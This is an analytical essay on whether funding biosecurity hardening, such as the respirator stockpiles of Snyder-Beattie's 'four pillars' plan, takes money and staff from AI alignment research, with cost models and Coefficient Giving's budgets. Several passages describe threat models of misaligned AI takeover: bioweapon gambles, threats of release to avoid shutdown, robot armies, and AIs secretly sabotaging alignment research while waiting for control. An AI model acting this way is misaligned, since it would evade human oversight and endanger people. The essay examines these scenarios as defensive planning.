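# Does biosecurity spending take money and people from AI alignment research?

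## The objection and the conditions under which it holds

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also covers AI security, model evaluation, policy, and training people for all this work. Many people in the field worry about misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seize control from humans, possibly by force. They class it as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

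Biosecurity protects people against dangerous pathogens, including engineered ones. Prevention is the part that keeps people from making or releasing such pathogens, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Because prevention may fail, biosecurity hardening aims to make people harder to kill with any pathogen, through respirators, clean indoor air, detection and stockpiles. *The four pillars*, a plan for hardening, rests on physical reasoning. Any pathogen has to get into a human body before it can do harm, so a barrier at the point of entry should work even against pathogens that nobody has thought of yet.

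The link to AI rests on a guess that an AI system, which can't catch a disease, might use biological weapons to take over. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described an AI that gambles on crippling humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added a version in which the AI only threatens a release so that nobody dares to shut it down. Good respirators and filtered air would weaken both strategies. Snyder-Beattie calls this "deterrence by denial", meaning that an attacker has less reason to use a weapon that probably won't work. He offered it as a side argument, though. When Wiblin asked why he had chosen biology over AI, he answered that the problem was tractable and extremely neglected, with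 fewer than 100 people working full time on the worst cases.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the argument a larger role in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes misaligned AI wiping out humanity with a bioweapon. Buterin replied that such an attack is far from certain to succeed if the defenders also have powerful technology. He wants more defence that protects potential victims and less that hunts down attackers.

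### The objection and who makes it

The objection is that the money and skilled people that go into biosecurity hardening would reduce existential risk more if they went into alignment research. On this view, hardening leaves humanity worse protected than it could have been, even if the respirators work.

A narrower form of the objection is that a dollar spent on hardening reduces the risk of AI takeover by less than a dollar spent on alignment research. This form is easier to defend because it doesn't count the benefit of stopping a pandemic that humans start. Someone who recommends respirators only as protection against AI has to answer it, but someone who would want them anyway can argue about the total reduction in risk instead.

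Nobody seems to have published either form of the objection as a worked-out argument about budgets, but people have published its premise, mostly in comment threads. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and disagreed with part of it. With superintelligence, he wrote, the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned; it may be tolerable if weaker ones are not. Abram Demski went further in the same thread, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan humans can come up with, so countering each known plan doesn't help much. He added that in the AI 2027 scenario the defensive technology would come from AI systems, which could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

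Kokotajlo conceded that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if a rival company with a friendly superintelligence deployed the countermeasures in time. He feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because physical infrastructure takes many years to roll out. This exchange is about whether hardening would work, not what a funder should give up for it. Demski's point about sabotage applies mainly to defences that AI systems would build later, and less to respirators that people made and stockpiled beforehand.

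On the allocation itself, the nearest thing to the objection is a comment on *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Cotra, 2025). Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's, had suggested that many generalists should leave AI safety for biosecurity. The commenter brought up the rule of thumb that one should work on "the thing that will be the dominant determinant of the future once developed". That is a real consideration, but the comment is one line long and doesn't address how much one more person would add. People who do write about this tend to agree with Cotra. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that too many people have moved into alignment and too few into biology.

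### Opportunity cost and the four conditions

The objection is a claim about opportunity cost, which David Henderson's encyclopedia entry *Opportunity Cost* defines as the value of the next-best use of a resource. The next-best use of money spent on a respirator stockpile might be a hospital wing rather than alignment research. Alignment research is the opportunity cost of hardening only if four conditions hold.

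1. The resource is fungible, meaning that it can move from one field to the other without loss. Here is a case where it can't: a mechanical engineer who designs respirator seals quits her job. No alignment team has work for her, and she goes to a car maker.
2. The resource is the binding constraint on alignment research, the thing that runs out first and so limits how much gets done. Suppose instead that a donor shifts $5 million from air filters to an alignment institute with plenty in the bank and two senior posts it can't fill. The posts stay empty.
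3. Alignment research has the higher marginal return: the next dollar or the next person does more good there, whatever the average one has done. This fails if every good alignment proposal already has a funder and the next million would go to a weak one. The same million might buy some country its first respirators.
4. Nobody else would otherwise pay. A donor turns down a study of deception in language models and buys respirators. If an AI company funds the same study a month later, alignment research has lost nothing.

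Money moves between fields more easily than people do. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, so someone who would be excellent in biosecurity but middling at machine learning would lose a great deal of impact by switching to alignment research. Personal fit matters much less for donors.

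The two fields may also be short of different things. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that biosecurity has a plan and available funding but lacks entrepreneurial people who can run a large project alone, while AI work is shorter of machine learning, communications and diplomacy skills. If so, moving such a person from biosecurity to AI would take away what biosecurity lacks most and give AI work something it needs less. Moving a dollar would do biosecurity little harm, but it would help alignment research only if that field is short of money. This evidence comes from one writer's conversations with people in the field and includes no figures.

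The condition about other payers can fail on the biosecurity side too. If a health ministry would buy the respirators without a donor's help, hardening can go ahead without drawing on money that might support alignment research, and the objection to hardening as a policy disappears. But a donor who buys them anyway has only saved the ministry money, so the objection to that donor's spending gets stronger. Private investors might also pay. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the future of biosecurity, describes a handful of new venture-backed companies, including Valthos with $30 million, though it also holds that the business case needs another pandemic to work.

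### A simple model of marginal return

Some arithmetic helps with the marginal return. 80,000 Hours splits the good that one extra dollar does into three factors, and *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the weight the framework gives to the last of them, writes them out as ratios:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

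The middle terms cancel, and good done per extra dollar remains. Call the first factor R, the size of the risk. Call the second f, the share of that risk that yields to a given proportional increase in effort: if f is 0.1, then 1 per cent more effort removes about 0.1 per cent of the risk. The third factor is 1/x, where x is the money already there, since one dollar on top of x dollars is an increase of 1/x. So:

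marginal return = R × f ÷ x

This is true by definition at any one moment, as long as f describes the current level of effort. Keeping the same f when the budget changes requires a further assumption, usually that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) defends this as a good first approximation for fields with many different kinds of problems, where people tend to solve the easy and valuable ones first. One of its examples is drug approval in the United States, where new drugs have accumulated at a steady pace while the resources spent on developing them grew exponentially.

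As an invented example, suppose AI takeover is a risk of 20 percentage points with 100 units of spending against it, biological catastrophe is a risk of 2 points with 10 units, and f is 0.1 for both.

| Field | R | f | x | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Biosecurity | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Biosecurity, with 2 points of AI takeover risk added | 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.04 |

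In the top two rows, AI carries ten times the risk and has ten times the money, so the next unit of money removes 0.02 of a point of risk in either field. An even split of 55 units each would be a bad mistake, since the next unit would then do ten times as much in AI. Moving 5 units from biosecurity to AI would also be a mistake, because the world would lose about 0.14 points of protection against pathogens and gain about 0.10 against AI. So the objection doesn't follow just from AI being the larger risk. On these numbers, it is right only when biosecurity spends more than a tenth of what AI does.

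The result depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects this assumption to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and he cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square-root curve in nascent fields. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats grantmaking returns as logarithmic by default but has modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a gentler curve, in which the marginal return is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. Under a gentler curve, a large budget counts less heavily against a field. If both fields in the example follow the same square-root curve, the next unit does about 3.2 times as much in AI as in biosecurity; with GiveWell's curve, it does about 4.2 times as much. Alignment research and work on worst-case pathogens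 are both young, so a defence of the objection could reasonably start with these gentler curves.

80,000 Hours warns that R and x must describe the same problem, and that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. The fewer than 100 people Snyder-Beattie refers to work on the worst cases and are part of a much larger biosecurity community. Biosecurity looks crowded if the whole community's budget is set against extinction risk alone, but nearly empty if only those people are counted. The same choice arises in AI, between counting only alignment research and counting all of AI safety.

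### The correction for AI takeover

The model so far treats the two risks as separate, which leaves out the reason for proposing hardening against AI at all. The repair is one extra term. Let T be the part of AI takeover risk that would vanish if pathogens stopped being a usable weapon. Then:

marginal return of biosecurity = (R + T) × f ÷ x

T is smaller than the share of takeovers in which an AI would use a pathogen, because an AI without one may win some other way. Suppose half of the 20 points involve a pathogen, and in four out of five of those cases the AI would have won anyway. T is then 2 points, as in the last row of the table, and the next unit spent on biosecurity does twice as much as the next unit spent on AI. If Demski is right, the AI would have won anyway in closer to five out of five of those cases, and T is near zero. That would defeat the case for hardening as a defence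 against AI, but biosecurity would still have its own 2 points and its return of 0.02.

T should be added to a published risk figure only if the figure doesn't already include it. When a commenter asked Cotra about the biological estimate she relied on, she guessed that it covers people who use AI to build weapons but excludes misaligned AIs that use bioweapons in a takeover. She thought this omission tilts the comparison towards AI, though not by a giant amount, because bioweapons are "just one path". The formula also favours biosecurity in one respect, because it applies the same f to T as to R, and a hostile superintelligence is presumably harder to defend against than a terrorist.

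One could also credit alignment research with reducing pandemic risk, on the ground that an aligned superintelligence would end pandemics. In the example, that would raise AI's R from 20 to at most 22, a small change, whereas adding 2 points of AI risk to biosecurity doubles its R. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes even the small addition. It argues that AI speeds up biology in general, including the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen, and that a superintelligence could remove the danger only by controlling what humans are able to do. If AI does speed up biology in this way, R for biology rises as AI improves, and an estimate that ignores AI progress is too low.

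## The four pillars plan: what hardening costs and what it would do against a hostile AI

In *The four pillars* (October 2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that most of a hardening plan could be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The plan has four parts: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and antibiotics. The estimate excludes medical countermeasures.

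Two months earlier, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, he had talked about a crash programme of about two and a half years. He chose that deadline mainly because he thinks people could meet it, and also because AI might help someone build a biological weapon sooner. He said that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a sprint.

### A plan to buy time

Snyder-Beattie expects medicine to end a catastrophic pandemic eventually, as vaccines did with COVID-19, but medicines take time to develop. The COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and developers now hope to produce new vaccines in 100 days, but the omicron variant infected about 80 per cent of China's population within six weeks. The rest of the plan is meant to keep people alive and essential services running until a medicine arrives.

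Protective equipment mostly means elastomeric respirators, which are reusable silicone half-masks with replaceable filters. Each one lets through about 1 per cent of particles. The model Snyder-Beattie favours also filters exhaled air, so when two people both wear one, the particles passing between them fall by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Because people can breathe out only so much aerosol, he thinks this would stop even measles. The filters last six months. Beards break the seal, and he admitted that he hadn't yet worn one for a full working week.

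People have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean indoor air. Glycol vapour, which is used in theatre fog machines, can disinfect it. American industry already makes enough of one type of glycol, for processing natural gas, to treat all the country's industrial floor space. The vapour can cut airborne pathogens 10,000-fold in a sealed room, but real buildings leak, so Snyder-Beattie expects a cut of about 30-fold. For worse cases, he suggests blowing air into houses through improvised filters. About 60 per cent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to do this, but so far it works only in theory. At the time of the interview, nobody was working on it full time.

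Detection means sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to find pathogens that nobody was looking for. This matters most for a disease that spreads for a long time before it causes symptoms, as HIV does. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, expected to be able to spot a new pathogen by the end of 2025 once about 1 per cent of a population had caught it. Snyder-Beattie wants to reach 0.1 per cent. If infections double every three days, that would give about 27 days' warning, instead of 17, before half the world has caught the disease. Wiblin pointed out that detecting a disease when a tenth as many people have caught it takes about ten times as much sequencing, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this is a big problem.

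### What the money buys

The written plan gives these prices:

| Part | Price | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | under $500 million, once | 30 million, for critical workers in the United States |
| Buildings | perhaps $5–10 million a year | tests, and a guidebook for sealing a building within two weeks |
| Detection | under about $100 million a year | finding a new pathogen at 0.1 per cent prevalence |
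| Medical countermeasures | none given | |

From October 2025 to the end of 2027, these prices add up to about $750 million, two thirds of it for respirators. The buildings line is cheap because it pays for research, not for converting buildings.

The respirator cost estimate assumes that manufacturers can make each one for under $17. Wiblin paid about $50 for his. At that price, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion, twice the budget for the whole plan. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that the price can fall to $10 with food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone, one filter instead of two, and production at scale. He hopes for $5, which some overseas manufacturers already claim to beat, but he says that isn't certain.

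Most of the larger figures in the interview are these unit prices multiplied by a number of people. Respirators for a billion essential workers worldwide would cost $10 billion, and one for everybody on Earth would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. Snyder-Beattie said that a philanthropist could protect Norway for $50 million and that there would then be "no more pandemics in Norway". At $10 each, that would buy five million respirators, nearly enough for Norway's population of about 5.6 million, but no detection, safe buildings or medicine. He also said that respirators are enough only for a while, and only against a disease that passes from person to person.

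The missing price, for medical countermeasures, could be the largest. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, which criticises how the United States government buys countermeasures, points out that developing just one often takes years and billions of dollars. Snyder-Beattie hopes that AI models will one day design many new antivirals and antibiotics as soon as a threat appears, but he doesn't think that can happen in two and a half years. So the $1 billion would pay for a delay, and the world would still need a cure.

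The plan also does little about attacks on crops or ecosystems. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part I*, Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 95 per cent of biological risk to attacks that target humans. His team asked what would happen if every crop died at once, and concluded that the United States could feed itself on bacteria grown on natural gas. This would take about $500 billion of new infrastructure. It would also need working gas and electricity supplies, which a hostile AI might attack.

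*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis published by the American research organisation RAND, supports the general approach. It studies three cases: a fast-spreading lethal pathogen, a silent one that infects people long before they show symptoms, and one that persists in the environment. For the fast case, it recommends stockpiling enough elastomeric respirators for the vital workforce and cleaning the air in vital workplaces. According to the report, single governments and possibly philanthropists could afford the investments. However, it assumes close to the best possible response from officials and the public, because it was meant to test the equipment and not the institutions. For the persistent pathogen, it mostly recommends building prototypes and answering basic questions.

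### The comparison with missile defence

Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence and that a respirator for every American would be "two orders of magnitude cheaper". Wiblin summarised this as 1 per cent of the cost. One per cent of $10 billion is $100 million, or about 30 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans, which is less than any respirator sells for.

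The comparison makes sense if one spreads the purchase over the 20 years that a respirator lasts in storage. One per cent of missile defence over 20 years is $2 billion, or about $6 per American. Snyder-Beattie does seem to have meant this. Just before making the comparison, he divided a $10 respirator by 20 years and got 50 cents per person per year. The result depends on the price, and on a shelf life that his written plan gives only as "more than 10 years":

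| Price of one respirator | Cost for 340 million | Yearly cost over 20 years, as a share of $10 billion | The same over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.7 billion | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| $10 | $3.4 billion | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| $50 | $17 billion | 8.5% | 17% |

So the claim is about right at $5, optimistic at $10, and off by a factor of eight at the price Wiblin paid. These figures exclude storage, delivery and spare filters, and the $10 billion is a round number for which Snyder-Beattie gave no source. Even so, the purchase would be small compared with a defence budget.

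That makes it a good argument to put to a government that already buys missile defence. It is much less relevant to alignment research, because a philanthropist who buys respirators wasn't going to buy interceptor missiles. He also pays the whole $3.4 billion at the start, so he can't spend it on anything else during the 20 years over which the calculation spreads the cost.

### What a hostile AI would make of it

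Wiblin put a version of the objection to Snyder-Beattie, saying that working on biology looks a bit silly if superhuman AI is coming soon. In his version, an aligned AI would protect people better than any plan made today, while a misaligned one would release ten diseases in quick succession and the plan would fail.

Snyder-Beattie answered that someone would still have to manufacture the masks and filters. AI speeds up information work more than manufacturing, so a hostile AI might design several weapons before a friendlier, smarter one could equip the public. He also doubted that the misaligned AI would have to be all-powerful. In his gambling scenario, an AI that isn't wildly superintelligent has escaped from its laboratory and expects rival laboratories to build stronger systems soon. It might try to stop them even with a small chance of success, provided it could survive without people.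 His idea of deterrence by denial applies best to this AI, because good defences would further reduce its chance of success.

Snyder-Beattie credited the gamble to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described several ways AIs might take over. They might invent overwhelming technology such as nanotechnology, or manipulate people with superhuman skill. They might build an industrial base that doesn't depend on humans and then kill almost everyone with bioweapons. They might take control of robot armies that governments had built to compete with each other, perhaps using bioweapons as well, though he thinks they might not need to. In the story he finds perhaps the most plausible, the AIs behave well, quietly sabotage alignment research, and wait while humans hand them control of industry and the military.

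Respirators would help a great deal in the industrial-base scenario, a little in the robot-army scenario, and not at all against an AI that waits for people to hand over power. Alignment research addresses all of these scenarios, at least in principle, because it targets the AI's goals rather than one of its weapons. But Greenblatt thinks the industrial-base scenario could happen with AIs that are only about as capable as humans, as long as they are fast and well coordinated. Such AIs might appear early, and they would have fewer other ways to take power.

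Deterrence might also lead an AI to delay an attack instead of abandoning it. Greenblatt thinks an AI has reason to strike early if it thinks AIs with other goals might replace it, or if it expects humans to get better at controlling it. He would like AIs to face a choice between acting early, when people might catch them, and doing useful work. If hardening removes the best early move, some AIs will wait. Waiting helps humans only if they use the extra time to make AI systems safer, so hardening would then be worth more when alignment research is well funded.

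Snyder-Beattie listed several ways in which the plan could fail against an AI:

- The AI could combine pathogens with cyberattacks, or with drones that pick people off.
- It could keep releasing new pathogens. He assumes that somebody stops the attacker after the initial release, which is reasonable for a terrorist but less so for a system hidden on many servers.
- It could trick people into making the next weapon by telling them that they are making a cure.

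He also thought more people might have to leave home than in an ordinary pandemic, to deal with the cyberattacks or shut down data centres. The plan's 30 million respirators are based on estimates of how many workers keep power, water and hospitals running, so a country fighting an AI would need a larger stockpile.

How well the plan works also depends on the pathogen. Greenblatt's list of possible weapons includes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. They could persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a respirator with a protection factor of 100 would be enough against them, because masks would not remove them from the soil. An attacker that studied the defences would have reason to prefer something like this. People would then depend on safe buildings, the least tested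 part of the plan.

### How much takeover risk runs through biology

Greenblatt gives no percentages for his routes, and Snyder-Beattie doesn't estimate what share of AI takeovers would involve a pathogen. In his plan, Snyder-Beattie acknowledges earlier ideas from Carl Shulman, whose podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) covers a similar range of routes: threats of mutual destruction with bioweapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, robot armies, and offers of technology to countries that collaborate. The episode's published description doesn't rank them. The number of routes doesn't show how likely each one is, since one may be far more likely than the others.

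Without an estimate, one can still work out how large the share would have to be. T was the part of takeover risk that would vanish if pathogens stopped being a usable weapon. Let P be the total risk of AI takeover, b the share of takeovers in which the AI relies on a pathogen, and w the share of those in which it would have won anyway by other means. Then:

T = P × b × (1 − w)

Using the earlier model, and assuming that both fields respond equally well to extra effort, the next dollar of hardening reduces takeover risk by more than the next dollar of alignment research if:

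b × (1 − w) > biosecurity spending ÷ alignment spending

Suppose, as an illustration, that a fifth of takeovers rely on a pathogen and that the AI would have failed without one in half of those. The left side is then 0.1, so hardening is the better choice on AI grounds alone if biosecurity spends less than a tenth of what alignment research does. If the AI would have failed without a pathogen in only one case out of twenty, the left side is 0.01, and biosecurity would have to spend less than a hundredth as much. The condition is hard to meet unless many of the AIs that attempt a takeover with a pathogen are weak.

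How much of the plan's value comes from AI depends on the same guesses. Snyder-Beattie puts the risk of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent within our lifetimes, and for the sake of argument he compared this with a 30 per cent chance of extinction from AI. At 2 per cent and 30 per cent, if a fifth of takeovers rely on a pathogen and half of those would otherwise have failed, T is 3 points and misaligned AI accounts for 60 per cent of the risk that hardening addresses. If only one in twenty of those would otherwise have failed, T is 0.3 points and the share drops to 13 per cent.

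So the argument Snyder-Beattie made in passing could account for most of the plan's value or very little of it, depending mainly on a number that nobody in this debate has tried to estimate. His 1 to 3 per cent may already include some of T, since he mentioned the AI gamble while explaining how a biological catastrophe could kill everyone.

### Short and long timelines

Michael Dickens's *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues against speeding up AI to prevent pandemics, but its argument also bears on the choice between hardening and alignment research. Dickens thinks the biological danger from AI lasts from when AI can speed up biology until a superintelligence controls everything. If that period is short, people have little time to misuse the new biology but also little time to solve alignment, so AI-driven biological risk is lowest when takeover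 risk is highest. A longer period gives alignment a better chance but prolongs the danger from pathogens.

If this is right, people who expect a sudden jump to superintelligence should favour alignment research over hardening against human misuse, while the case for hardening is stronger for those who expect a slow transition. Funders who don't know which to expect have a reason to support both, because each is most useful in the scenario where the other is least useful.

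One commenter on the post objected that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biological research without also speeding up the institutions that manage it. Another suggested steering AI towards monitoring for dangerous materials, which could gain a lot of time. A third guessed that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades, whereas Dickens thinks humanity currently has almost no ability to make one. If that guess is right, hardening already has value today, however quickly AI develops.

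Dickens's argument is about biological risk that humans cause with advanced knowledge, and it doesn't cover an AI that uses a pathogen itself. If a dangerous AI appears before the end of 2027, most of the plan will be unfinished, although any respirator a worker already has will still protect that worker. Someone who thinks this has a 40 per cent chance should cut T by up to 40 per cent. But alignment research that starts now also takes time to produce results, so they should discount that too. Short timelines favour whichever project can finish sooner, and a factory order for an existing design may well finish before a research programme.

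Short timelines make respirators more expensive per year of useful protection. A $10 respirator with a 20-year shelf life costs 50 cents per person per year. If the question of AI takeover is settled within five years, the other 15 years are worth nothing as a defence against AI, and the cost rises to $2 per person for each useful year.

If timelines are long, a respirator stockpile might need replacing before a dangerous AI arrives. Respirators bought in 2027 would expire in 2047 if they last 20 years, but in 2037 if they last only 10. It would then make sense to wait for prices to fall from $50 to $10, except that human attackers may become able to make such pathogens in the meantime. A misaligned AI that appears late would probably also be strong and have many other ways to win, which makes T small. The case for hardening as a defence against AI is therefore strongest if weak, hostile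 AIs appear after the respirators are in place and before anyone builds much stronger AIs.

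## Coefficient Giving: one funder that pays for both

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It pays for both alignment research and biosecurity work such as respirators, so if biosecurity takes money from alignment research anywhere, the effect should show up in its budgets.

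### What each field receives

In early September 2026, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, gave totals for both fields in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Her AI figures cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people).

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Biosecurity as a share of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 18% |
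| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 19% |
| 2026 | over $1 billion, expected for the whole year | over $150 million, up to early September | about 15% |

The 2026 ratio compares about eight months of biosecurity grants with twelve months of AI grants. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace until December, they will reach about $225 million, and the ratio will be a little over a fifth. But the pace varies. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. In its later newsletters, it announced new grants and calls for applications but gave no new totals.

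Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets both slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so growth in one didn't require cuts in the other. This is weak evidence that biosecurity doesn't take money from AI, because the AI budget might have grown even faster without it. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, gave better evidence that the funds compete. He wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation tries to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, and that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

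He didn't say which funds lose out to which. AI safety and biosecurity together made up only about two fifths of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. It also pays for global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. In 2026, it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets, funded jointly with GiveWell. If Snyder-Beattie's team spent less on respirators, some of the savings might go to malaria nets rather than AI safety.

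The AI column also includes much more than alignment research. The closest published figure is for technical AI safety, which Berger says rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Biosecurity spending was 65 per cent of that figure in 2024 and 41 per cent in 2025, much higher percentages than when it is compared with the whole AI column.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. That single grant was as large as the whole biosecurity total and slightly more than Coefficient Giving spent on all technical AI safety in 2025. It also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. Another $68 million over three years went to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and doesn't do alignment research. So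 even if money moved from biosecurity to AI, it wouldn't necessarily pay for alignment research.

### Is the split right?

By the earlier formula, if both fields respond equally well to extra effort, their budgets should be proportional to their risks. When Ajeya Cotra advised some people to leave AI safety for biosecurity, she put the existential risk at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. At the midpoints, 25 and 2 per cent, biosecurity should receive 8 per cent as much money as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's ratio is about twice that. With its 2025 budgets, the next dollar would have done about 2.3 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity.

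This supports the objection, but the gain from moving money would have been modest. To reach the balanced ratio of 8 per cent in 2025, Coefficient Giving would have had to move about $34 million from biosecurity to AI safety. If f is 0.1 for both fields, the move would have reduced AI risk by about 0.23 percentage points and raised biological risk by about 0.15, a net reduction in risk of about 0.08 points. The balanced ratio is also very uncertain. It is 3 per cent if AI risk is 30 per cent and biological risk is 1 per cent, and 15 per cent if they are 20 and 3 per cent.

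If both fields followed a square-root curve instead of a logarithmic one, the balanced ratio at the midpoints would be 0.6 per cent. The balanced budget for biosecurity in 2025 would have been about $3 million instead of $65 million. That would justify closing most of the programme, unless biosecurity is much more tractable.

One defence of the actual split is that biosecurity is more tractable, though at the midpoints it would have to be about twice as tractable. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the four pillars could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. If so, and if the same proportional increase in AI safety spending would remove less than a quarter of AI risk, the split gives biosecurity too small a share. But nobody knows how much AI risk the money would remove, and Snyder-Beattie's team was estimating the effect of its own plan.

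The other defence is that biodefence also reduces the risk from AI. If it could address a tenth of AI risk, or 2.5 percentage points, biosecurity would address 4.5 points of risk instead of 2, and the balanced ratio would rise to 18 per cent, almost exactly Coefficient Giving's actual ratio. The tenth is an assumption, though it matches the earlier illustration, in which a fifth of takeovers rely on a pathogen and half of those would fail without one.

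Snyder-Beattie's writing makes this defence harder to assess. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part I*, he guesses that most existential biological risk comes from indirect routes, including AI takeovers that use biological weapons. If the 2 per cent already covers those takeovers, the balanced ratio stays at 8 per cent. But in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, he divides the risk among human sources, then treats AI attackers as a separate category that might dominate the rest. If human sources account for the 2 per cent and AI attackers add more than another 2 points, the ratio should be above 16 per cent. He warns that this second breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics".

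### One funder is not the whole field

In the formula, x is what everybody spends, and Coefficient Giving is only one funder. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which lists the main funders and estimates their budgets, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, a little above Oehlsen's total, and at $1 billion in 2026. The listed funders together gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to a little over half. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another.

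This could change whether the split looks balanced. If nobody else paid for work on catastrophic biological risk, the $150 million would be about 8 per cent of the $1.8 billion for AI safety, which is the balanced ratio without any credit for AI takeover. The funder's own split would look lopsided, but it would make the whole field's split about right. Others do pay for biosecurity, so the field's true ratio is higher. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which would lower the ratio.

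For the same reason, Coefficient Giving should put its next dollar where total spending by all funders is furthest below the balanced level. That depends on what other funders do, which Coefficient Giving can't control, so one can't judge it by whether its own budget matches the risks.

### When staff time runs out before money

Oehlsen wrote that staff time is "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact". A recruitment post from spring 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explains that someone has to find a project, check it, and sometimes recruit a person to lead it before any money can go out. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. Hiring rounds often end with fewer recruits than planned,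 and the organisation had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

The donors have plenty of money left. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz has about $11 billion and Good Ventures has about $10 billion more. At $1 billion a year, that would last about 20 years even without growth. The couple want to give almost all of it away as fast as they can, but so far their wealth keeps growing.

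If staff time is what limits Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, its biosecurity grants mostly don't take money from alignment research. If it canceled a $20 million respirator grant, the money would wait with its other unspent funds until a grantmaker had time for it, and no alignment team would receive any of it that year. The money may still reach alignment research later, so how much the field loses to the respirator grant depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If that is decades away, the $20 million might pay for good research in the 2030s. If it is three years away, some of the money will probably still be unspent by then. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have the least reason to object to the money this funder spends on respirators.

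They do have reason to mind how Coefficient Giving's staff spend their time. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he was looking for grantmakers who could learn a new field and distribute tens of millions of dollars. The AI teams also hire generalists, some straight from university, so the same person might apply for either job. Suppose she would move $20 million a year in biosecurity or $30 million in AI safety. If a dollar does equal good in both fields, she would do 1.5 times as much good in AI safety. If a dollar does 2.3 times as much good in AI safety, as the midpoint risks imply, she would do about 3.5 times as much good there.

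The first of those figures is invented, and the amount of money moved is an imperfect measure. Snyder-Beattie said that very few of his team's grants begin with an application. A grantmaker does the first 5 per cent of a project herself to understand it, then looks for someone to run it. Berger thinks that starting new organisations takes far more work per dollar at first but can do more good later. The AI teams are also moving towards this approach, so their advantage in dollars per grantmaker may shrink.

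One commenter on the recruitment post doubted that a lack of staff was holding up grants. He named five AI safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo. He also pointed out that another funder brings in temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the other funder should stop.

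A member of Coefficient Giving's staff gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It may want other funders, and their money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the organisation's standard for grants.
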